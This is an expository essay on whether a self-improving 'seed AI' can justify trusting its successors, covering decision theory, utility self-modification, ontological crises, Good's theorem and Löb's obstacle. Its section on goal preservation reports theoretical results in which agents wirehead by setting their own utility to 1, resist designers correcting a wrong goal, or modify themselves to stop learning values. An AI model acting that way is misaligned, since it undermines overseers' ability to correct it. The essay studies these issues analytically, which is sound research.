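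The seed can prove that each choice is best by its own standard, and thinking longer would only lead it to the same theorem. An experiment wouldn't help either. If the seed ran a thousand trials of each design with early scans, the one-boxers would end up with far more money. But the seed would have predicted that result, and its theory already explains that the one-boxers got more because they had a million dollars in front of them.

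Soares and Fallenstein describe a more costly case, which they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system has time to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If it made itself refuse all such demands, the researcher could foresee this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent regards the researcher's forecast as independent of anything it does now. If the forecast is that it will pay, the virus is coming, and refusing would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. It therefore rejects the rewrite. Depending on how one draws the causal picture, it might even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

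Rewriting itself earlier would not help the seed either. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) observes that if a predictor relies on a person's DNA at birth, causal decision theory favours taking both boxes at every later point in that person's life. A seed's equivalent of DNA is the code its builders first wrote.

Soares and Fallenstein argue against relying on a smart AI to find and repair faults in its own decision theory. They say a system has reason to get better at hitting its current target, but this gives it no reason to change the target. They count the system's way of working out what would happen if it acted differently as part of the target. In both cases above, the system wants the right thing, which is more money, and the trouble comes entirely from how it evaluates its options.

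### Has the causal seed failed?

A causal decision theorist would say that the seed was right about both scans. After an early scan, the million is either there or it isn't, so a successor that leaves the $1,000 behind simply loses $1,000. If the scan is late, the seed should build an agent that will later act irrationally, just as it can be useful to make a threat that would be foolish to carry out. On this view, a rational agent will sometimes want its future self to be irrational. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce accept this consequence.

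Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory of choice to approve of its own use, which is close to requiring that it tile. They think it would be odd if people had to hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones to stop them from adopting the correct theory and ending up poorer. This is a good argument for someone designing an agent, as the seed is. But it assumes that a theory should be judged by how its followers fare. Causal decision theorists deny this, though they agree about how much money each theory's followers get.

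We can see the limits of proof without settling this. An evidential seed would build a one-boxer even after an early scan, because doing so would be evidence that the million is there. It could prove that this choice is best by its own standard, and the causal seed could prove that the opposite choice is best by its standard. They cannot both be right about the early scan, so at least one of them has a valid proof in favour of the wrong successor.

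### Keeping a goal that is wrong

The same thing can happen with a seed's goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, with every action, both does something in the world and makes a choice about its future self. In one version, it chooses its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, which scores each history of actions and observations from 0 to 1. The agent adds up its scores over time, multiplying each score by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for every step into the future. The paper judges the agent's performance by its original utility function and proves a theorem for each of three ways of valuing the future.

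A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best option is to switch to a function that always returns 1, which gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). In the paper's example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, types a command that sets its own utility to 1, which leaves it no reason to win.

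An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent between modifications and may wreck itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts that its modified self will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original function, in all the situations it actually reaches. This agent ignores the bug, because a self that scores every position as perfect would win fewer games. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The theorem covers every optimal policy, while an earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy does not modify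 itself. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

The theorem is reassuring if the original function is right, which the paper assumes. If the function is wrong, the agent will resist designers who try to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns about values will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score, even though exploring is how it would discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

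Suppose a realistic seed has a utility function that gives no weight to the suffering of pigs. A successor that came to care about pigs would sometimes spend resources on them, which is a waste under the seed's function. The seed would therefore reject this successor, even if caring about pigs were an important moral discovery, and it could prove that the rejection was correct under its own function.

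### When the goal no longer refers to anything

In that model, utility depends on the agent's own actions and observations, which it can still identify after it changes its mind about the world. Goals about the world itself are less secure. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The old goal has no definite meaning in the agent's new ontology, its inventory of what exists. Unlike the seed that ignored pigs, this seed has a standard that gives the successor no score, so "the successor serves my goal better" isn't yet a statement it could prove.

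De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to define the goal by the agent's observations, such as a high reading on a thermometer, because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a reading may tamper with the instrument.

The paper proposes translating the goal instead. The method looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's states, and another map back, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. The maps can give probabilities where no exact match exists. The agent then scores a new state by the old states it corresponds to.

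The paper tries this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. A search finds a map that matches the new end cells with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The map matches the middle cell with the old second and third cells, with a probability of about one half each. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would expect.

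But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell about a half. The old goal doesn't determine whether the middle cell is really half as good, because it didn't distinguish between the two. A seed could prove that its successor pursues the translated goal, but it would first have to choose a translation, and for goals involving persons or wellbeing that choice would be philosophical. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models.

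### A seed that is unsure

The seeds that went wrong over the boxes and the pigs were certain of their standards. A seed that is unsure of its standards can do better because of a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good, the statistician who described self-improving machines in 1965, proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the agent's decision. Frank Ramsey had worked out an unpublished version in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

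Suppose the seed is 60% confident that insects do not matter morally and 40% confident that they do. It has a bold plan, worth 10 if insects don't matter and 0 if they do, and a cautious plan, worth 0 if they don't matter and 10 if they do. If it has to choose now, it takes the bold plan, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A successor that found out the truth before choosing would raise the expected value to 10. One that reached the right answer 80% of the time, whichever view was true, would raise it to 8. The seed should approve even this successor, although there is a 44% chance that the successor will conclude that insects matter and overrule the seed's present opinion.

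The general proof is short. Write Aⱼ for the available actions, eₖ for the things one might learn, and EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) for the expected utility of an action given what one has learned. The two options are then worth:

Deciding now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

Learning first: Σₖ P(eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

Someone who learns before deciding can pick the best action for each possible discovery, instead of a single action for all of them. The action they would have picked without learning is always one of the options.

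Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extends the theorem to learning by thought alone, which matters here because philosophical progress often involves no new observations. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, restate the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent, one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, trusts a better-informed version of itself. They call this a statistical version of Vingean reflection.

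The insect example is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents because the seed's goal stays the same throughout. That goal is to act well according to whichever moral view is true, and only the seed's beliefs about which view is true will change. By contrast, the seed that ignored pigs would have had to give up one of its goals.

### What the argument requires

The information has to be free, and gathering it must not spoil the choice. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

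Learning can also lower your expected payoff when a predictor is involved. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines that you can look out of the window before choosing between a black box and a white one. If a predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box. If she expected you not to, she put $2 in the white box. You think these are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which you expect to contain $1 on average. If you look, you will conclude that she probably foresaw it and take the black box, which you now expect to contain only 50 cents on average. So a causal decision theorist would rather not look. Skyrms had argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory. This case seems to be an exception, though it requires a predictor who acts on whether she expects you to learn.

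A seed that follows evidential decision theory has more trouble, because it could prefer a successor that knows less. Skyrms points out that someone who follows this theory would turn down a free look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and being a person who does that is evidence that the box is empty.

Good's theorem also assumes the agent's values are settled. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a counterpart for values the agent has not fully worked out. For example, a seed might value "protect animals" at 5 because it thinks there are two ways to do so, one worth 3 and the other 7, but doesn't yet know how to tell them apart. Acting on the vague goal gets it 5 on average, while after reflection it can choose the one worth 7.

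The theorem requires the present value to equal the value the agent expects to assign after reflection, so it doesn't cover a seed that foresees its values drifting in a particular direction. London and Mohseni also limit the theorem to reflection that spells out commitments the agent already has. It therefore gives the seed that ignores pigs no reason to approve a successor that would care about them.

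The seed's range of views must include the truth. Updating multiplies the probability of each view by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a view that starts at zero stays at zero. If the truth about insects were some third view on which both plans are worthless, the seed would still mistakenly expect to gain from its successor's research. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that this is normal for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is too small to hold a complete model of that world, so the truth is not among its hypotheses, and many theoretical guarantees fail. A seed could reserve 10% of its confidence for views that nobody has thought of, but it would then have to estimate how good each plan would be if one of them were true, and it is hard to see what it could base the estimate on.

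A little doubt might lead the causal seed to approve a one-boxing successor. Suppose the seed is 99% confident in causal decision theory and 1% confident in evidential decision theory, and weights the two theories' valuations accordingly. After an early scan, a one-boxing successor loses $1,000 by the causal calculation and gains $979,000 by the evidential one. The weighted result is 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800 in favour of one box, and any confidence in the evidential theory above about 0.1% gives the same choice. But this treats a dollar of evidential value as equal to a dollar of causal value, which neither theory implies. A rule for weighing theories of choice is itself a theory of choice, and the seed could have got that wrong too.

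Finally, the seed has to believe that its successor will learn, and won't merely change its mind. Skyrms states this as a condition on probabilities. If q is any claim, then

P(q | the later probability of q is x) = x.

Ulysses violates the condition when he sails towards the sirens. He expects to think the rocks harmless after hearing them, but he knows the rocks will be just as dangerous. So he arranges to be unable to act on his new opinion.

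In the insect example, a successor that was right only 20% of the time would be worth 2, less than the 6 the seed can get by choosing now. If this successor only gave advice, the seed could do the opposite and expect 8. But a successor that has taken over acts on its own conclusions. The seed should hand over the decision only if it thinks the successor will be right more than 60% of the time.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that the probability condition is too strict for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make any decision for you, and they prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure.

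Such trust can be limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues observe that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out your bananas. *Local Trust* points out that even when someone is a better judge than you, combining their opinion with yours can sometimes improve on theirs alone, which is a reason for a successor to keep a record of what the seed thought. A seed may have excellent grounds for trusting its successor in mathematics, where it can check the answers. But to use Good's argument in philosophy, it would have to expect the successor's philosophical judgements to be more accurate than its own, which is nearly what it wanted to prove.

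## Why can a reasoner not prove that an equal or stronger successor is sound?

A seed AI has to approve its successor before the successor has proved anything. This is a problem even in mathematics, which looks like the easiest subject in which to trust a successor because the seed can check proofs that it could never have found. In their 2013 draft paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that approving a successor is hard even when it uses the same axioms and rules as the seed.

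### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent in their paper has a goal and a theory T, and it takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves the goal. For example, the agent might be clearing old explosives from a warehouse. T contains Peano arithmetic and a description of the crates, the building and the agent's robot arm. An action is good if it moves a crate out without setting anything off. The agent lifts crate 12 only after proving that doing so is good. If it does nothing, the crates stay where they are and no harm follows.

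Now suppose that this agent is a seed, and that one of its options is to build a faster successor and give it the arm. The successor would use the same theory and follow the same rule. The seed first has to prove that the successor's actions will all be good, and by the Vingean principle it cannot do this by predicting them one at a time. So it argues in general terms:

1. The successor's code moves the arm only after finding a proof in T that the movement is good. So for every action b, if the successor takes b, then T proves that b is good.
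2. For every action b, if T proves that b is good, then b is good.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is good.

The seed can prove the first statement by examining the code, and the third follows from the other two. But the seed has to prove the second statement in T, which is impossible if T is sound, even though that statement seems the safest of the three to anyone who trusts T.

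### Löb's theorem

Write Prov(A) for the sentence of arithmetic that means "T proves A", and → for "if ... then". The theorem comes from Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), and it applies to any theory T that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.

Peano arithmetic can prove Prov(A) → A only in the trivial case where it already proves A, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. This limit applies even though everything a sound theory proves is true, which makes Prov(A) → A true for every sentence A.

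The proof resembles a puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. This puzzle does not arise in arithmetic, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, however, and Löb used a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then A". The argument then needs an extra premise, Prov(A) → A, to get from "A is provable" to A.

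A result of Gödel's, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that such a sentence L exists. The proof also uses three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A), because T can verify an actual proof step by step.
- (b) T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B), because joining the two proofs gives a proof of B.
- (c) T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), because T can carry out the reasoning behind (a).

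Suppose that T proves Prov(A) → A. Then T also proves each of these lines, where ↔ means "exactly if":

| | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (Prov(L) → A) | The diagonal lemma supplies an L with this property. |
| 2 | Prov(L → (Prov(L) → A)) | Line 1 gives a proof of this implication, so by (a) T proves that there is one. |
| 3 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A) | By (b), joining a proof of L to the proof in line 2 gives a proof of "Prov(L) → A". |
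| 4 | Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)) | By (b) again, a proof of "Prov(L) → A" and a proof of "Prov(L)" together give a proof of A. |
| 5 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)) | This is (c). |
| 6 | Prov(L) → Prov(A) | Line 5 supplies the extra condition in line 4. |
| 7 | Prov(L) → A | This combines line 6 with the premise Prov(A) → A. |
| 8 | L | By line 1, L is equivalent to line 7. |
| 9 | Prov(L) | T has just proved L, so (a) applies. |
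| 10 | A | This follows from lines 7 and 9. |

The first six lines hold for any sentence A, and the premise comes in only at line 7. If A is "0 = 1", the premise amounts to the claim that T is consistent. So a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In the warehouse example, A is the sentence "b is good". The Löbian obstacle is that the seed can prove "if T proves that b is good, then b is good" only for actions that it can already prove good. If it could prove this for every action, it could prove that every action is good, including dropping a crate from the roof.

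The obstacle is not evidence that T is unreliable. If the successor showed the seed a particular proof, the seed could check it and draw the conclusion itself. The obstacle applies only to trusting proofs the seed has not yet seen.

### Successors with weaker theories

The seed can complete its argument if its own theory is stronger than the successor's. Let T₁ be T together with the following axiom for every formula A(x):

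For every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x).

This is a reflection principle. When A(x) is "x is good", the principle is the statement that the seed could not prove in T, so a seed that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. That successor cannot approve another agent that uses T, only one that uses a weaker theory. (Peano arithmetic, for example, proves the soundness of any theory that uses only finitely many of its axioms.) We can get a longer line of successors by adding the same kind of axiom for T₁, which gives T₂, and so on. A seed that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, the last of which uses T.

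Starting from an infinite ordinal can make the line of successors longer, but the line is still finite because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. The ordinals extend the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ with n finite. A seed that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any finite n, because the axioms of Tₙ₊₁ are among its own, but it cannot approve one that uses T_ω. It therefore has to choose a finite number, say a billion, and its descendants count down from there. A seed that starts at ω + ω can step down to ω + 1,000, take a thousand steps to ω, and then choose a new finite number.

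The goal was a better reasoner, but here every successor can prove less than its parent. A billion successors could still be enough if the purpose is to get through a long series of rewrites without disaster. If T is as strong as ZF, even the last of them could do nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

### An example of what is lost

Reuben Goodstein described a sequence of whole numbers in 1944 that illustrates the loss. Start with a number, say 4, and write it as a sum of powers of 2, writing any exponents in the same way. This gives 2². Replace every 2 with a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. Write 26 using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and carry on with larger and larger bases:

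| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number, even though the numbers grow for an extremely long time. From 3 it runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 the number of steps has about 121 million digits. The last column shows why. Its entries are ordinals that get smaller at every step, even while the numbers grow. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end, just as the seed's line of successors did.

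For any particular starting number, such as 4 or 5, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that the sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

Let T be PA. A seed that uses T₁ can prove the general statement, because it can prove that PA proves each case, and its reflection principle then lets it conclude that the statement holds for every x. Its successor, which uses PA, cannot prove the general statement. Suppose the successor is considering a program that accepts any starting number and runs the sequence down to 0, and will install it only after proving that it always halts. The successor will never install the program, although the seed could have proved that it always halts.

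### Successors with stronger theories

A successor whose theory S is stronger than T is no easier to approve, because S proves everything that T proves. If the seed could prove in T that whatever S proves is true, it could also prove in T that whatever T proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for a sound theory. For example, a seed that uses PA cannot prove that ZF is sound or even consistent.

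Yet a better philosopher may well accept axioms that the seed lacks. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) notes that philosophers once held that axioms must be self-evident, but now widely accept that one can also argue for them from their consequences and from how well they fit with the rest of mathematics. Judging such arguments takes some philosophical skill.

The most modest new axiom for a seed to consider is that its present theory is sound. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, distinguishes several ways to put this:

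| Principle | What it adds to T |
|---|---|
| Consistency | T does not prove 0 = 1. |
| Local reflection | For each sentence A: if T proves A, then A. |
| Uniform reflection | For each formula A(x): for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x). |
| Global reflection | Every sentence that T proves is true. |

Consistency is only a minimal condition for soundness. Uniform reflection is the version used above to build T₁. Global reflection expresses soundness in a single sentence, but it needs the concept of truth. T cannot define truth for its own sentences, so one has to add it to the language and supply axioms for it.

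None of these additions produces a theory that proves its own soundness. T₁ proves that T is sound, but proving that T₁ is sound requires T₂.

### Adding soundness again and again

In 1939 Alan Turing asked how far one could get by repeating this step. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), he considered adding local reflection to a theory such as PA, then adding local reflection for the result, and continuing through the infinite ordinals. A limit stage such as ω combines the axioms of all earlier stages. Turing proved that every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" becomes provable by stage ω + 1 if the process is set up suitably.

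This result depends on a trick behind the words "in a suitable way", so it is less useful for settling open problems than it sounds. A reflection principle has to refer to a theory, and if the theory has infinitely many axioms, it does so through a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms.

A simplified version of the trick uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program lists the axioms of PA and, after each one, tests another even number. If it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it adds "0 = 1" to the list. If the conjecture is true, the program lists only the axioms of PA. Adding the axiom "the theory that this program lists is consistent" then gives a two-line proof of the conjecture. A counterexample would have put "0 = 1" on the list and made the theory inconsistent, so there is no counterexample.

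The proof is valid and its axioms are true, but it is useless to anyone who doubts the conjecture, because they have no reason to think that the program lists only the axioms of PA, and so no reason to accept the new axiom. Pakhomov and colleagues make the same point about Turing's own construction, which hides the statement inside the program for stage ω.

Turing conjectured that his process would eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that this is false for local reflection but true for uniform reflection. His proof uses increasingly entangled versions of Turing's trick. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs and work out how many stages are needed. ω + 1 stages are enough to prove any true statement of the form "this program halts on every input", provided one can freely choose how to describe the stages.

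So a seed does not need to climb very far, but it must choose the right program at each limit, and no mechanical rule can do that for it. If one could, we could write a program that follows the rule and lists everything that becomes provable along the way. It would list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) adds that picking out a path that leads to every arithmetical truth is harder than picking out the truths themselves. Feferman stressed that we learn little from his theorem about what we can come to know.

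A cautious seed could avoid tricks by moving to a new stage only after proving that its description of the stages gives an ordering with no infinite descent. It would gain some strength this way. Starting from PA, it would prove Goodstein's theorem after one step. But Halbach notes that this process eventually runs out of orderings it can use. It ends at the ordinal ε₀ or the larger ordinal Γ₀, depending on the resources allowed at each step.

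### Does accepting a theory commit you to its soundness?

The seed cannot derive any of these new axioms from its current theory, so it needs another reason to accept them. Many philosophers think it has one, because anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its soundness, even though this does not follow from the axioms. It would be odd, for example, to believe the axioms of PA while doubting that PA is consistent. Walter Dean, a critic of this idea, named it the implicit commitment thesis.

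The obvious argument for soundness starts from the axioms. If you accept them, you think they are true, and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem is true, however long its proof. Brauer points out that this argument makes the commitment to soundness explicit, because it derives soundness from the theory together with some principles about truth, and one can then ask what justifies those principles.

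Brauer proposes an argument that does not mention truth. A statement is mathematically certain for you if you have no mathematical reason to doubt it, and any reason to doubt a theorem is also a reason to doubt the axioms from which it follows. If the axioms of T were certain for you but you had some reason to doubt "if T proves A, then A", you would have to think it plausible that A follows from the axioms and is nevertheless false. That would give you a reason to doubt the axioms, contradicting the assumption that they are certain. Brauer also requires you to recognise that the theory, as described to you, has axioms you accept, so the argument does not apply to the program that tested Goldbach's conjecture.

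The premise about doubt seems right, but a seed that is considering new axioms can hardly be expected to be certain. Brauer's own example of a theory we can be certain of is Robinson arithmetic, a few simple facts about addition, multiplication and order that are much weaker than PA. If the seed is not fully confident in its axioms, it will not be fully confident that they are sound. That may still be good enough, because doubt about the axioms does not accumulate as more theorems are derived from them.

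In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) derive a commitment to uniform reflection from two assumptions that look weaker. The first is that restating a theory's axioms without adding theorems gives you no new commitments. The second is that if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of your theory, and this is provable by very elementary means, then you are committed to "for every x, A(x)".

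Their argument uses the fact that, for any particular string of symbols p and number n, T proves "if p is a proof of A(n), then A(n)". If p is not such a proof, T can verify that it isn't. If p is such a proof, then T proves A(n) by p itself. We can therefore add all these conditional statements to T as axioms without gaining any theorems. By the first assumption, this adds no commitments. By the second, you are committed to the general statement that for every p and every n, if p is a proof of A(n), then A(n), which is uniform reflection.

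For a theory T like PA, you can accept either assumption alone without committing yourself to anything new. Together they take you from infinitely many instances, each of which T can prove, to a general statement that it can't. Goodstein's theorem requires the same step. Someone who thinks PA marks the limit of what we can know about numbers would therefore reject at least one of the assumptions.

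Dean objects that such people exist and seem reasonable. Daniel Isaacson has argued that PA has a special status among theories of arithmetic, and William Tait has defended finitism, which is even more restrictive. If one can coherently accept exactly these theories and nothing stronger, the thesis is false. Brauer answers that the thesis does not apply to Tait's finitist, who has no description of the theory that they could recognise as a list of things they accept. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's position refutes the thesis in full generality, but argues that a slightly weaker version is enough for agents like us. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, argue that positions like these are compatible with the thesis, properly stated.

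Halbach's 2026 lecture is more sceptical. Suppose a seed started with PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction", and followed the rule "add reflection to whatever you accept". This theory is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency, so adding reflection would produce a contradiction. Halbach calls the example silly because nobody should have accepted that theory to begin with.

Another of his examples, which is harder to dismiss, begins with PA and a few natural principles about truth, such as that "not A" is true exactly if A is not. These principles also apply to sentences that mention truth. The theory proves nothing about numbers that PA doesn't, and it is a natural setting for a proof that logic never leads from truth to falsehood. We can then add global reflection, then global reflection for the result, and so on. At every finite stage, everything the theory proves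 about numbers is true. But if we collect all the finite stages and add reflection once more, the theory becomes inconsistent. So if the thesis is right, someone who accepts the starting theory, which seems reasonable, is implicitly committed to an inconsistent theory, and therefore to every statement.

Halbach does not treat this as decisive, because a defender of the thesis could reply that the starting theory is unreasonable. PA doesn't face this danger. If PA is sound, adding reflection for it gives another sound theory, and so does every later addition along a genuine ordering. But to do philosophy, a seed will need to reason about truth as well as numbers, and it can't assume that reflection is harmless there.

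Halbach suspects that "Implicit commitment is a delusion." On this view, people who feel committed to a theory's soundness quickly picture a structure in which the axioms hold, or accept a theory of truth. They then piece together an informal proof of soundness and forget that they used anything beyond the theory itself. This seems to describe well what most of us do when we agree that PA is consistent. It is also a problem for a seed AI, because its builders would have to supply those extra resources and may not have noticed what they are.

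One can also argue for the new axioms on their merits. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) defends adding to PA the statement that PA is consistent, partly because the resulting theory fits into the hierarchy of theories that mathematicians find natural. It also appeals to the implicit commitment thesis, while granting that philosophers still dispute that thesis. A seed could reason this way too, but it would have to judge how much weight to give fit and fruitfulness.

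Even if the thesis is correct, Löb's theorem still blocks the proof-seeking seed, because the seed acts only on theorems of T and a commitment is not a theorem. Its builders can give it T₁ instead. It can then approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁.

### What the seed can still prove

The seed can prove conditional results. Suppose that the successor acts only on proofs in T that an action will never cause an explosion. Consistency is enough to guarantee a "never" claim, and T can prove this about itself. So the seed can prove:

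If T is consistent, then no action of the successor ever causes an explosion.

This theorem is useful because a single assumption covers every action the successor will take. If the builders are confident that T is consistent, it may be all they need to approve the successor. But suppose they let the seed and its descendants act on such conditional theorems without asking. An agent with this permission is in effect using the theory "T plus the consistency of T". To approve a successor with the same permission, it would need the consistency of that larger theory, which it cannot prove from the consistency of T.

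Some successors with extra axioms carry no extra risk of contradiction. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that if ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. PA can prove this. A seed that already relies on ZF can therefore prove that a successor with these two extra axioms will not run into a contradiction unless ZF is inconsistent.

In other cases the seed can show that the new theory agrees with the old one about numbers. The theory ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to PA, but it proves exactly the same statements about numbers alone, as Pakhomov and colleagues note. The seed can prove this in PA and conclude that a successor using ACA₀ will be as reliable about numbers as the seed is. Some of these statements have far shorter proofs in ACA₀, so the successor could be much more capable in practice.

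The seed can also prove many things about the successor's code without assuming anything about soundness. For example, it might prove that the successor will find every proof the seed would have found, in half the time, or that the successor never sends a command to the arm before its proof checker has finished.

All these results, including the Löbian obstacle, concern the strength of theories, which is only part of philosophical competence. The successor that takes one box in Newcomb's problem can use the same mathematical axioms as the causal seed that rejects this successor. The two would get the same answer to any calculation but disagree about which calculation should decide the choice. A seed could also extend its theory from PA up to ε₀ without getting any closer to knowing whether insects matter morally.

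## Which designs get round Löb's theorem, and what do they cost?

If a seed acts only after proving in a theory T that the action is good, Löb's theorem stops it from handing over to a successor that follows the same rule. To get round this, some researchers give the successor a slightly different theory, some let the seed act on less than a proof that the action is good, and others replace proofs with probabilities.

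A design can get round Löb's theorem and still be of little use to a seed AI trying to build a better philosopher. We can test each design on three possible successors: a copy of the seed, one that finds proofs by new methods but checks them in the seed's theory, and one that reasons from new assumptions. An example of the third is a successor that uses ZF, built by a seed that uses Peano arithmetic (PA).

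### A chain of theories that never ends

A line of successors that counts down from T₁₀₀, or from an infinite ordinal, always ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains constructions in which the line never ends and no successor falls below a fixed level of strength. A simplified version uses theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each containing PA. The program that lists the axioms of Uₙ also checks whether any number from 0 to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If it finds none, it adds the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁, which is the axiom that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.

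If ZF is consistent, the program never finds a contradiction, so each theory in the endless sequence proves that the next one is reliable. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no theory proves its own reliability.

The theories are also consistent if ZF is. Suppose ZF were inconsistent, and the first proof of a contradiction had the number p. The chain would then stop at the theory with index p, which would just be PA. The theory before it would be sound, and so would every earlier one, back to U₀. ZF can therefore prove that if ZF is inconsistent, U₀ is sound. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that too, and so could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF cannot do this if it is consistent.

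The price is that the theories are consistent without being sound, and a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2013 shows why that matters.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button. Any day will do, but the agent would rather not press it today. So it leaves the button alone if it can prove that doing so will lead to somebody pressing it later, and otherwise presses it.

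Suppose the agent on day n reasons in Uₙ. It can argue, "If I leave the button, tomorrow's agent will either press it or leave it. That agent will leave the button only if it has proved in Uₙ₊₁ that the button will still be pressed, and whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. So the button will be pressed either way." This proof is valid in Uₙ, so the agent leaves the button. The next day's agent does the same, and nobody ever presses it.

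None of these theories is sound, because each one proves the false statement that ZF has a contradiction, and therefore that the chain stops somewhere. If a theory is consistent, though, its proofs that something never happens can still be trusted. A seed clearing explosives from a warehouse could therefore use the chain to make sure that no successor ever sets anything off, but not that any successor ever clears the warehouse.

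A sequence of agents whose theories count down from T₁₀₀ to T does not have this problem. The last agent uses T, which doesn't let it trust a successor, so it presses the button itself. A deadline also works, because on the last day there is no later agent to leave the button to.

The paradox is a problem for a seed AI whose goal is for some successor to answer a hard philosophical question, because leaving the question to a wiser successor will nearly always look sensible.

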